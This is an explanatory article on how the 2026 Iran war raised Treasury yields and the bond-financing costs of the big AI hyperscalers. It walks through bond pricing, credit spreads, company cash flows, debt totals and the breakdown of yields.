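# How the 2026 Iran war raised Big Tech's cost of borrowing for AI

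## The March 2026 rate rise and the basics of corporate borrowing

The interest rates at which large US companies borrow rose in March 2026, during the first weeks of the Iran war. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were then planning to spend about $630 billion over the year, most of it on data centers for artificial intelligence. They had long paid for such projects with their own cash, but by 2026 they were borrowing for a growing share of them. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described this shift in March in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Because they were borrowing more, these companies could no longer mostly ignore interest rates.

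The Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever wrote on March 30 that the spike in market borrowing costs since the war began "could not have come at a worse time" for Big Tech. According to *Bond blues hit Big Tech at the worst time*, AllMind AI's short digest of the column, US technology firms planned to spend over $600 billion on AI that year, and the war and the energy shock were making borrowing more expensive.

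The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, had cut off about 20% of global oil and gas flows. Brent crude, the main international oil price, had risen 85% since the start of the year, its biggest quarterly rise since 1990. But oil prices and interest rates do not always move together. On March 30, bond yields fell even though oil climbed further above $100 a barrel, because investors had begun to worry more about weak growth than about inflation. Borrowing costs were still up over the weeks since the war began, which is the period McGeever's claim covers.

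A day later, Rocky Swift reported in *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* that Melissa Otto, head of research at the financial data business S&P Global Visible Alpha, said persistently high oil prices could force technology companies to revise their spending in the first and second quarters. None had yet signaled a cut. Otto's reasons were mostly unrelated to bonds: data centers use a great deal of electricity, and expensive energy hurts consumers and company earnings. High oil prices could therefore reduce AI spending even if interest rates did not change, which makes it harder to blame any later cutback on borrowing costs alone.

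### Where the $630 billion comes from

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A 100-megawatt AI data center can cost more than $4 billion, according to Reuters' *How Big Tech's $630b AI splurge will fall short*, and about 70% of that goes on servers and graphics processors. At that price, $630 billion would buy roughly 150 such data centers.

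The total is the sum of what the companies told investors in late January and early February. *Big Tech's quarter in four charts* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) puts it at more than $630 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon had forecast $200 billion, Alphabet as much as $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, which leaves about $110 billion for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) arrived at the same total for the same companies. Microsoft's share is the least certain because its financial year ends in June, so its spending for the calendar year has to be estimated. That estimate also depends on how long Microsoft would sustain the 66% increase in quarterly capital spending it had just reported (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

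On the same day, Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gave about $650 billion for the same four companies. Meta's forecast alone could account for the $20 billion gap between the two totals, because it ranged from $115 billion to $135 billion.

The forecasts also cover slightly different things. Meta's range includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases on credit. Amazon's $200 billion covers the whole company, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, listed robotics and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips among the reasons for it. Calling the full $630 billion "AI spending" is therefore a little loose. *Financing the AI Supercycle*, published by the Japanese bank MUFG in December 2025, estimated the 2026 capex of five companies at $602 billion and tied roughly 75% of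 it, or $450 billion, directly to AI. The same share of $630 billion would be about $470 billion.

MUFG's fifth company is Oracle, a database and cloud firm. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centers. The $630 billion excludes Oracle, but Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* included it and reached about $700 billion. The bank Morgan Stanley's own figure was $630 billion for the other four and $811 billion for the top 11 providers of cloud computing and infrastructure. Those 11 include smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing.

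S&P Global's figure for the four, which Swift reported, was $635 billion, up from $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. Reuters' *Tech Giants Scramble to Invest $650 Billion in AI Infrastructure in 2026* (2026) reported that the hedge fund Bridgewater put the same four at $650 billion, up from $410 billion. The two estimates differ more for 2025 than for 2026, even though 2025 was already over. The growth rate is 66% on S&P's numbers and 59% on Bridgewater's.

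Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, estimated hyperscaler capex at $646 billion, or about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Edwards (2026) in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. Morgan Stanley put its $630 billion figure at 2.2% of GDP, while Wolf Street put $700 billion at 2.1%. The two must have used different GDP figures, since the larger sum is the smaller percentage, so these estimates are only precise enough to say that capex is about 2% of GDP.

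| Estimate | Companies | 2026 capex | 2025 capex | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFG | Five, with Oracle | $602 billion | | MUFG |
| Company forecasts, added up | Four | More than $630 billion | | Varghese and Rooprai |
| Morgan Stanley | Four | About $630 billion | | Reuters |
| S&P Global | Four | About $635 billion | $383 billion | Swift |
| Apollo | "Hyperscalers" | About $646 billion | | Edwards |
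| Bridgewater | Four | About $650 billion | $410 billion | Reuters |
| Wolf Street | Five, with Oracle | About $700 billion | | Wolf Street |
| Morgan Stanley | Top 11 providers | $811 billion | | Reuters |

All of these are plans, and all but MUFG's rest on what companies said in early 2026. The companies soon raised them. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Sharon Goldman, Fortune, 2026) reported that by late April the four-company total could pass $700 billion. Reuters' commentary on the $630 billion argued that the companies would struggle to turn their budgets into working data centers, since nearly 60% of data center projects had run more than three months late the year before and transformers could take up to 100 weeks to arrive in Europe. Late projects can also delay borrowing, so a spending plan is only a rough guide to how much debt a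 company will need and when.

### How a bond works

Large companies do much of their borrowing by selling bonds. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose a company sells a bond with a face value of $1,000, a coupon of 5% and a maturity of ten years. The face value is the amount the company repays at maturity, when the ten years are up. The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of the face value, so the company pays $50 a year. (Most US companies pay half of this every six months, but this example assumes one payment a year to keep the arithmetic simple.)

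The yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and holding it to the end. More exactly, it is the rate *y* that makes the remaining payments, discounted back to the present, add up to the price:

Price = 50/(1+*y*) + 50/(1+*y*)² + … + 50/(1+*y*)⁹ + 1,050/(1+*y*)¹⁰

If an investor pays exactly $1,000, the yield is 5%, the same as the coupon. At any other price, the yield and the coupon differ.

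Bond prices fall as yields rise because a bond's payments are fixed. If market rates rise and similar new bonds pay 5.5%, or $55 a year, nobody will give $1,000 for the old bond, which still pays $50. Its price has to fall until a buyer does equally well from either. The old bond pays $5 a year less for ten years, or $50 in all, but money received in the future is worth less than money today. Discounted at 5.5%, the shortfall comes to about $38, so the old bond trades at about $962. At that price, it also yields 5.5%.

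The same rise in yields lowers a bond's price more when the bond has longer to run, because the buyer receives below-market interest for more years. The price would fall to about $995 with one year left and to about $927 with thirty years left.

### Treasury yields and credit spreads

Investors compare a company's bond with US government debt, known as Treasuries. A Treasury's yield is its yearly return, and a company's credit spread is the extra yield it pays above a Treasury of similar maturity. Bond traders measure differences in yield in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the rise from 5% to 5.5% in the example is 50 basis points.

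The spread pays the lender mainly for the risk that the company will not repay its debt. Bondholders do not share in a company's successes. They need confidence that they will get their principal back with interest, as Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025) put it, and they ask for a higher yield when the debt looks riskier. In February 2026, the spread on the bonds Alphabet had just sold in the United States was small, at less than 1 percentage point, according to Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026).

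Suppose the 5% in the example is a 4.25% Treasury yield plus a spread of 75 basis points. If the Treasury yield rises to 4.75% and the spread doesn't change, the company has to pay 5.5% on its next bond, even though lenders consider it no riskier than before. (These numbers are invented, and the half-point rise is not an estimate of the actual rise in March.) Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) made the same point about the real companies in July, saying that their borrowing costs would be rising even if investors had no concerns about their finances, because Treasury yields were rising. A strong credit rating keeps the spread small, but it doesn't protect a company from a rise in Treasury yields, which make up most of the interest rate for a borrower like Alphabet.

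### The Federal Reserve's rate and market rates

Journalists often write that "interest rates rose" without specifying which ones. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a policy rate, which is a target range for the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. Investors set the yields on ten-year and thirty-year Treasuries by buying and selling them. Those yields depend partly on where investors expect the policy rate to go over the life of the bond. Investors can change their expectations at any time, so long yields can move without any decision from the Fed.

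On March 30, 2026, for example, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said that policy was in a "good place" and that officials could "wait and see" how the energy and supply shocks affected prices and employment. Even so, market borrowing costs had been climbing since the start of the war. McGeever was describing a rise in these market rates, which are the ones that matter to a company selling a ten-year bond.

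### Who pays when yields rise

Now that yields have risen to 5.5%, the bond the company sold at 5% trades at $962. The investor who holds it has lost $38 on paper. The company has lost nothing, because it still owes $50 a year and $1,000 at the end. If it had spare cash, it could buy back its own debt at a discount.

The company pays more when it sells its next bond. To sell that bond for $1,000, it must offer a coupon of 5.5%, and it will pay the extra $5 every year for ten years, even if market rates fall back a month later. On $1 billion of new bonds, that is $5 million a year. The same happens when an old bond matures and the company borrows again to repay it. Interest on floating-rate loans changes as market rates do, but most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 ran for more than five years, according to the BIS. A rise in yields therefore increases these companies' interest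 bills gradually, as they issue new bonds.

The war could have had little effect on the companies' interest costs if they had finished borrowing by February, but they had hardly started. Technology companies borrowed around $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*.

The war may have raised the coupons on new technology bonds by pushing up oil prices and, through them, Treasury yields. Higher coupons add to a company's interest bill, and a big enough bill might lead it to build less. Some analysts think heavy borrowing for AI also pushes up Treasury yields, which would make further borrowing more expensive.

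## Why profitable companies borrow to build data centers

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, yet its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its spending on property and equipment (capex). It can be negative while profits are high because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years the company uses it, but builders and chip suppliers must be paid much sooner. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in those three months. The company deducted only $8.4 billion from its profit for depreciation, the quarter's share of the cost of all the equipment it already had.

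### How much a company has to borrow

Whatever a company spends has to come from somewhere, so its borrowing follows from its other cash flows:

Borrowing needed = capital expenditure + dividends and buybacks + debt repaid − operating cash flow − cash drawn down − new equity

Operating cash flow is what customers pay, less what the company pays its staff, suppliers and tax authorities. New equity is money from selling new shares. If a company adds to its cash instead of drawing it down, it has to borrow more.

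Alphabet borrowed $56.2 billion in the first half of 2026, although its second-quarter results show that it could have covered its outlays without new debt (Alphabet, 2026). Its operations brought in $84.9 billion, and it raised another $49.6 billion by issuing shares. It spent $80.6 billion on capex and $5.2 billion on dividends, repaid $5.3 billion of debt and bought back no shares. Those outlays totaled $91.1 billion, which left about $43 billion before any borrowing.

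The difference of almost $100 billion went partly on things that the short formula leaves out, and partly into Alphabet's savings.

| Alphabet, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| Dividends (no buybacks) | 5.2 |
| Debt repaid | 5.3 |
| Acquisitions and intangible assets | 33.7 |
| Non-marketable stakes in other companies, net of sales | 20.4 |
| Payments related to employee stock awards | 12.1 |
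| Other items, net | −1.6 |
| Operating cash flow | −84.9 |
| New equity | −49.6 |
| **Borrowing needed with cash unchanged** | **21.2** |
| Added to cash and marketable securities | 35.0 |
| **Actual borrowing** | **56.2** |

The cost of data centers therefore doesn't fully explain why Alphabet borrowed $56 billion. Its capex was $41 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, and its operating cash flow was $21 billion higher, which left a gap of $20 billion. Alphabet more than covered that gap by stopping share buybacks, on which it had spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Even without the new equity, the short formula gives a borrowing need of only about $6 billion, roughly the amount of old debt that Alphabet repaid. It spent far more than that on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Some of those stakes, though not data centers themselves, may be in AI companies,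 and nobody can trace which dollar paid for what.

By the summer, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash its operations brought in. Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, to $42.3 billion, while capital spending more than doubled. Part of the drop in cash flow came from inventory, which had grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the start of the year. Alphabet didn't explain the inventory growth, though it had begun selling complete systems of its own AI chips.

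Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter, together more than four times its negative free cash flow. Some of this money appears to have been raised in advance. Rijo calculated that Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If its operations again bring in $42 billion, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short. The gap could be much wider in 2027. Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion that year, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), while its operations brought in about $180 billion over the 12 months to September 2026.

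### Cash flow at the five hyperscalers

Amazon's position is similar, on a larger scale. Its operating cash flow rose 29% over the 12 months to September, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Free cash flow had been $38.2 billion in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025, according to the results Amazon (2026) published in February. Its capex plan for 2026 had grown to $220 billion, from the $200 billion it announced in February and the $128 billion it spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund the plan (鲍, 2026).

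Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026), nearly double the figure of a year earlier, and it also paid billions in legal settlements (Gerut, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

Microsoft is the exception. It sold no bonds in 2026, while the other four companies did, according to Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). Its free cash flow was still positive, as the Chinese news service 财联社 noted in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), even though its capex rose 30% to $45.2 billion. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

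In the table, all amounts are in billions of dollars, with the year-earlier figure in brackets.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Bonds sold in 2026, all currencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July to September | 42.3 (48.4) | 51.4 (24.0) | −9.1 (24.5) | About 80 |
| Amazon | 12 months to September | 168.3 (130.7) | 210.7 (115.9) | −42.4 (14.8) | About 99 |
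| Meta | July to September | About 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 25 |
| Microsoft | July to September | | 45.2 (about 35) | Positive | None |
| Oracle | | | | | 25 |

Amazon's capex and Meta's operating cash flow are each the difference between two published figures. The capex figures aren't fully comparable, because Amazon's is net of equipment sales and incentives and Microsoft's includes finance leases.

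The five companies together still had more cash than debt at the end of 2025, according to *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (Gerut, 2026). Oracle had by far the weakest balance sheet. It owed about $125 billion by October, and its cash was shrinking every quarter, the news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times.

Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026 and $98.2 billion of long-term debt, up from $126.8 billion and $46.5 billion six months earlier. Its holdings grew more than its debt, but only $35 billion of the increase was cash it had put aside. The other $80 billion or so must have come from gains on securities it already owned, or from stakes that became easier to sell. Alphabet would owe tax on the gains if it sold those securities, so it couldn't spend the full $242.5 billion on data centers. Its deferred tax liability rose from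 $0.9 billion to $22.8 billion over the same six months.

### Why the published debt totals differ

Estimates of how much these companies have borrowed range from less than $160 billion to nearly $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest total covers only bonds in dollars. For 2026, up to late November, Brill listed $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle, or $158 billion in all. Amazon and Alphabet also sold about $71 billion of bonds in other currencies, which brings the total to about $229 billion. Brill's figure for Alphabet's share of that total, $80 billion, matches the sum of the about $31 billion of debt the company raised in the first quarter, $20.3 billion from bonds in the second and $28.7 billion in the third.

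Hyperscalers had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, according to Bloomberg data cited in *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. If Brill's figures are right, that total must include foreign currencies, since the dollar bonds hadn't reached $160 billion even by November. Together, the two totals also leave only about $10 billion of sales between mid-August and November. Either the companies sold few bonds in the autumn, or the two counts cover slightly different companies. For 2025, 金融界 gives $108 billion on Bloomberg's count and $121 billion on Bank of America's, which covers the five largest hyperscalers. On either count, the companies roughly doubled their bond sales in 2026.

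The $500 billion figure covers the whole technology sector. AFP's article in The Straits Times dates the borrowing from January 2026, but an AI-generated summary that the newspaper attached to it says the borrowing began in 2024. The article is more reliable, and its date is consistent with JPMorgan's forecast, reported by 金融界, that technology, media and telecoms companies would sell $540 billion of dollar bonds in 2026.

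These figures are all amounts borrowed over a period. In total, the five hyperscalers owed about $420 billion, according to Gerut's March article. Oracle, the smallest of the five, owed about $124 billion of that.

The "$1 trillion borrowing binge" in the same article's headline refers to $969 billion of commitments counted by the credit rating agency Moody's, including $662 billion for data center leases that hadn't started. The companies haven't borrowed this money, but they have committed to spend it, and for some companies the commitments are far larger than the debt. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services, including chips, servers and electricity. It had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that hadn't begun and guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations. The bond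 totals don't include any of these amounts.

| Total | Whose | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $158 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Dollar bonds sold in 2026, to late November | Brill |
| $229 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | The same, plus bonds in other currencies | Brill |
| Nearly $220 billion | Hyperscalers | Bonds sold in 2026, to mid-August | 金融界 |
| About $500 billion | Technology sector | Borrowing, January to September 2026 | The Straits Times |
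| About $420 billion | Five hyperscalers | Debt outstanding in early 2026, without leases | Gerut |
| $969 billion | Five hyperscalers | Commitments, mostly leases not yet started | Gerut |

### Why borrow with cash in the bank?

In June, Alphabet could have paid off all its long-term debt and still had well over $100 billion left. Companies in that position have several reasons to borrow anyway.

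One reason to borrow is tax. US companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit, so at the federal tax rate of 21%, $50 of interest costs $39.50 after tax. They can't deduct dividends. This is a good reason to prefer debt to new shares, but a weaker reason to prefer debt to spending cash, because interest earned on cash is taxable. A company that borrows at 5% and keeps the same amount in the bank at 4% pays a net 1% a year before tax and 0.79% after.

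Holding a large cash reserve while borrowing is still cheap for the security it provides. In the second quarter, Alphabet earned $1.4 billion of interest and recorded $1.3 billion of interest expense, so it held a very large reserve and a lot of debt at almost no net cost.

A reserve is also useful because cash flow is hard to predict. In the third quarter, inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash, whereas a year earlier they had supplied $3.8 billion. A company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment can't easily stop paying for it after a bad quarter. A reserve also gives the company some choice over when to borrow, so it can wait out a few weeks of high interest rates, such as those of March 2026.

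Another argument for borrowing is that a data center earns money over many years, so it makes sense to pay for it with long-term debt. A company that used short loans would have to keep renewing them at unknown rates. This argument works well for land, buildings and power lines, but less well for chips, which account for most of the spending and wear out or become obsolete long before a 30-year bond matures. About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter was for short-lived assets such as processors, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社.

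Finally, new shareholders, unlike bondholders, would get a part of every future profit, which would make each existing share worth less. Investors call this dilution. A company that is confident about its data centers would rather borrow than share the profits, but it has to repay the debt even if the data centers fail.

### Alphabet's share sale

Even so, Alphabet sold a lot of stock in 2026. Gerut put its June equity raising at $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, but Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion by the end of that month. It had also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of further shares gradually, mainly to pay taxes on employees' stock awards, but hadn't yet sold any. Gerut's figure probably includes some of those future sales. With the $12.4 billion from the third quarter, Alphabet had raised about $62 billion from new shares by the end of September,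 compared with about $85 billion from new debt.

About $19 billion of the money Alphabet raised in June came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. The dividend is 6.25% a year, or roughly $1.2 billion. Hyperscaler bonds yielded close to 5% in March, according to Gerut, or just under 4% after the tax deduction for interest. Alphabet never has to repay the $19 billion, but the preferred stock costs it more each year than bonds would have and will dilute the other shareholders when it converts.

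The dilution was small. Alphabet had 1.2% more shares outstanding at the end of June than at the start of the year, including shares given to employees. Even so, the stock fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when Alphabet published its third-quarter results. Gerut reported that technology analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing the company for paying for AI with shareholders' money. Google's search revenue had also grown more slowly than analysts expected, which may well have mattered more.

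Oracle is also using both debt and equity. In February it said it would raise a total of $45 billion to $50 billion during the year.

### Free cash flow is shrinking, but earnings are growing

In March, Anders Persson, the head of fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, told Gerut that the AI boom differed from the dot-com bubble because most of the companies that borrowed in the 1990s had no free cash flow, and some had no revenue. The hyperscalers still have plenty of revenue, but three of them have since reported negative free cash flow, so the difference in free cash flow has largely disappeared.

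The hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion, according to Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and lenders often use it to judge how much debt a company can carry. Brill invests in bonds like these, and Invesco's portfolios may hold these companies' debt.

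Brill describes the increase in debt as "nearly matched" by the increase in earnings. The comparison is even more reassuring than he makes it sound, because the companies borrow the $365 billion once but earn the extra $323 billion every year. If they put all the extra earnings toward the new debt, they could repay it in about 14 months.

EBITDA doesn't subtract what the companies spend on data centers. It also leaves out depreciation, which is how that spending eventually reduces their profits. Alphabet's depreciation was already 49% higher in the third quarter than a year before. EBITDA can therefore look healthy however much a company spends on data centers. It is still a fair sign that the companies could pay their debts if they stopped building, which matters a lot to lenders.

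Earnings aren't growing at every hyperscaler. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion, although its revenue rose 26%. The settlements account for some of the fall, so one quarter doesn't prove much, but the hyperscalers' combined earnings can grow even when one of them has a bad year.

The reassuring view also depends on a forecast. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. He cites a projection that their EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would multiply it by 2.2. Growth of 15% a year would multiply it by only about 1.5. Even if the forecast is right, the companies will have to find about $200 billion in 2027, nearly as much as they raised from bonds in 2026, before paying dividends or repaying old debt. Brill says Invesco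 is holding some money back because he expects the bonds to get cheaper, which would mean higher interest rates for the companies that sell them.

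## How the war raised Treasury yields

Ten-year Treasuries yielded 3.96% at the close on Friday, February 27, 2026, the lowest level of the year. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. By March 27, the yield had touched 4.48%, its highest since July 2025 (Taborda, 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield Hit 8-Month High*). A hyperscaler that sold a ten-year bond that week started from a base rate about half a percentage point higher than a month before.

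The closing Treasury yields of February 27 are a natural baseline for the war's effect. They were 3.38% for two-year debt, 3.96% for ten-year and 4.63% for thirty-year, according to *Bond Market Update* (2026), a daily report from the market news service Briefing.com. Other sources differ by a few basis points because they measure yields differently. The U.S. Treasury, for example, estimates its official yields from bid prices at about 3:30 p.m. (*Daily Treasury Rates*, 2026).

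In the first month of the war, yields rose by about 54 basis points on two-year Treasuries, 49 on ten-year and 36 on thirty-year, according to CME Group, which runs the main exchange for Treasury futures. Briefing.com's closing figures agree to within a basis point. The table's oil price is for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US grade.

| Close | 2-year | 10-year | 30-year | WTI, per barrel |
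|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 3.38% | 3.96% | 4.63% | $67.06 |
| March 6 | 3.56% | 4.13% | 4.76% | $90.86 |
| March 27 | 3.92% | 4.44% | 4.98% | $99.51 |
| March 30 | 3.83% | 4.34% | 4.91% | $102.92 |
| March 31 | 3.80% | 4.31% | 4.89% | $101.15 |

February 27 was an unusually low starting point, though. The ten-year yield had fallen 28 basis points during February, partly because investors worried that AI would disrupt some businesses and so expected lower interest rates. At the end of March it was only 14 basis points higher than at the end of 2025, and the thirty-year yield was only 4 basis points higher. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), the record of the group that sets the policy rate, describe the ten-year yield as "little changed" between late January and mid-March. February's fall might have reversed without a war, so the 48-basis-point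 rise after the attack is only a rough estimate of what the attack caused.

### From the Strait of Hormuz to expected inflation

Iran answered the airstrikes with missiles and drones, and by March 4 it had closed the Strait of Hormuz. Oil from Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could no longer reach most of its buyers, and by March 12 those countries had cut their output by at least 10 million barrels a day. The price of WTI crude rose 35.5% in the first week of the war and 50.8% in March as a whole.

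The price of oil for delivery in later years rose much less. The Fed's market manager told its policy committee on March 17 that this could mean investors expected most of the price increase to be short-lived. If oil jumps and stays at its new price, annual inflation is higher for twelve months and then drops back, because the price is no longer rising. If oil jumps and then falls, inflation later dips below where it would have been. Either way, a single jump in oil has little direct effect on average inflation over ten years.

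Inflation swap prices matched that reasoning. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual inflation rate, so the fixed rate shows roughly what inflation investors expect. The one-year swap rate rose by nearly 50 basis points between late January and mid-March, while measures for later years hardly moved. An extra 50 basis points of inflation for one year adds 25 basis points to the average over two years, but only 5 to the average over ten.

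Annual consumer price inflation rose from 2.4% in February to 4.2% in May, as CME Group noted. In April, some Fed officials observed that expensive fuel was also pushing up shipping costs and airfares, and several pointed to fertilizer costs. The effects of an oil shock can outlast the rise in the oil price because other businesses pass on their higher costs and workers may ask for higher pay.

### From expected inflation to the Fed's expected rate

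The Fed aims for 2% inflation and can raise its policy rate to slow spending. An oil shock makes it harder to decide where to set the rate, because expensive oil raises prices but also leaves households with less to spend on other things. The Fed could reasonably raise rates, cut them or wait, and investors had to guess which it would do.

Before the war, investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The Fed's January minutes put market expectations at one or two quarter-point cuts during 2026, and the median respondent to its survey of market professionals expected two. The policy rate was then between 3.5% and 3.75%, so a two-year yield of 3.38% made sense only if investors thought the rate would fall. On the morning of February 27, futures prices implied about an even chance of a cut by June, according to *Bond Market Update*.

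Four weeks later, investors saw nearly a 50% chance of a rate increase by December, Taborda reported. Investors calculate these odds from futures contracts on the overnight rate. For example, if futures prices imply a December rate 12 basis points above today's, and the only possible outcomes are no change and a 25-point increase, the implied chance of an increase is about 50%. Moving from one or two expected cuts to a 50% chance of an increase raises the expected year-end rate by roughly 37 to 62 basis points. The two-year yield rose by 54 basis points, so the change in the Fed's expected rate could account for most or all of that rise.

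Other estimates of the odds were lower. Reuters' *Yields rise further as uncertainty persists around Iran conflict* (2026) gave a 32.6% chance of a rate increase by year-end, a day before the "nearly 50%" estimate. The Fed's estimate for the period up to early 2027, based on options prices, was about 30% in mid-March and still about 30% in late April. The "nearly 50%" is therefore better read as a peak during a week when investors were nervous than as their settled view.

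Professional forecasters changed their minds even less. In April, the median respondent to the Fed's survey still expected two cuts over the next year, though later than before. Respondents give the most likely path of rates, whereas a market price reflects all possible paths, including unlikely ones with large increases. Investors also pay extra for protection against outcomes they fear, which makes those outcomes look more probable than investors believe they are.

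Fed officials also shifted toward higher rates, but less than the market did. More officials in March than in January wanted to tell the public that a rate increase was possible, and many mentioned the risk of a persistent rise in oil prices, according to The Korea Times (2026). Their median projection still showed one rate cut in 2026.

### What a yield is made of

The chain from oil to the Fed explains the two-year yield fairly well. It explains less of the ten-year yield, which matters more to companies that borrow for a decade. One way to see this is to divide a yield into two parts:

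Yield = average expected short rate + term premium

The short rate is the overnight rate that the Fed controls. Someone with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year Treasury, or lend overnight and renew the loan every day. If investors cared only about the expected return, the ten-year yield would equal the average short rate they expected over the ten years. In practice they usually want an extra return, called the term premium, for locking up their money at a fixed rate, since the bond will lose value if rates rise.

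If the war had made investors expect the overnight rate to be half a point higher for two years and then return to the path they had expected before, the two-year yield would have risen by 50 basis points. The ten-year yield would have risen by about 10, because the extra half point would apply to only two of the ten years, and the thirty-year yield by about 3. The two-, ten- and thirty-year yields actually rose by 54, 48 and 35 basis points.

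Yields rose most at short maturities, as expected from a temporary shock, but a purely temporary shock would have raised short yields by much more than long ones. The two-year yield rose 54 basis points and the ten-year yield rose 48. If each yield is treated as a simple average of yearly rates, the ten-year increase totals roughly 480 basis points over ten years. The first two years account for 108 of those (two times 54), which leaves 372 for the other eight, or about 47 a year. Investors were asking for almost as much extra yield per year for 2028 to 2036 as for the next two years.

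Investors may have expected the Fed to keep rates higher for a decade, or they may have wanted a larger term premium. In March the Fed's market manager attributed "a substantial fraction" of the changes in yields to the term premium. He said it had probably risen because the war had made the future more uncertain and because investors were changing their positions. Nobody can observe a term premium directly, so his conclusion depends on the Fed's model.

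Traders' reports fit the explanation about positions. On March 26, Tom di Galoma of the broker-dealer Mischler Financial told clients that banks and money managers were selling bonds ahead of airstrikes they expected that weekend. Demand was also weak at the Treasury's auctions that week. An auction of $44 billion of seven-year notes drew bids worth 2.43 times the amount on offer, below the average of 2.5. Vail Hartman, a strategist at BMO Capital Markets, told Reuters that the weak auctions had added to the selling the war had started.

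The other common way to divide a yield uses inflation:

Yield = real yield + breakeven inflation

The US government also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is called the real yield, because investors earn it on top of inflation. Breakeven inflation is the yield on an ordinary Treasury minus the yield on a TIPS with the same maturity. If the ordinary bond yields 4% and the TIPS 1.8%, breakeven inflation is 2.2%, and an investor who expects higher inflation should prefer the TIPS. Breakeven inflation reflects expected inflation but also includes some compensation for the risk that inflation will be worse than expected.

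In April, the Federal Reserve used a model to estimate how the components of Treasury yields had changed since the war began. For the two-year yield, it found a large rise in expected inflation, partly offset by a fall in the expected real interest rate. Investors expected inflation to rise by more than the Fed's interest rate, which would reduce the cost of borrowing after inflation. The Fed considered that combination typical of a supply shock. For the ten-year yield, expected inflation had risen much less, and the risk premium had also grown.

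The usual explanation, that higher oil prices raise inflation, which raises yields, therefore fits short-term debt best. Hyperscalers mostly sell longer-term bonds, and the base rate for those rose in March largely because investors wanted more compensation for holding them while the outlook was uncertain.

### Days of war news and peace news

Monthly changes can't show that the war caused any of this, because many other things happened in March. Daily changes are a better test. If the war was raising yields, they should have fallen on days when hopes of peace grew and risen again when those hopes faded.

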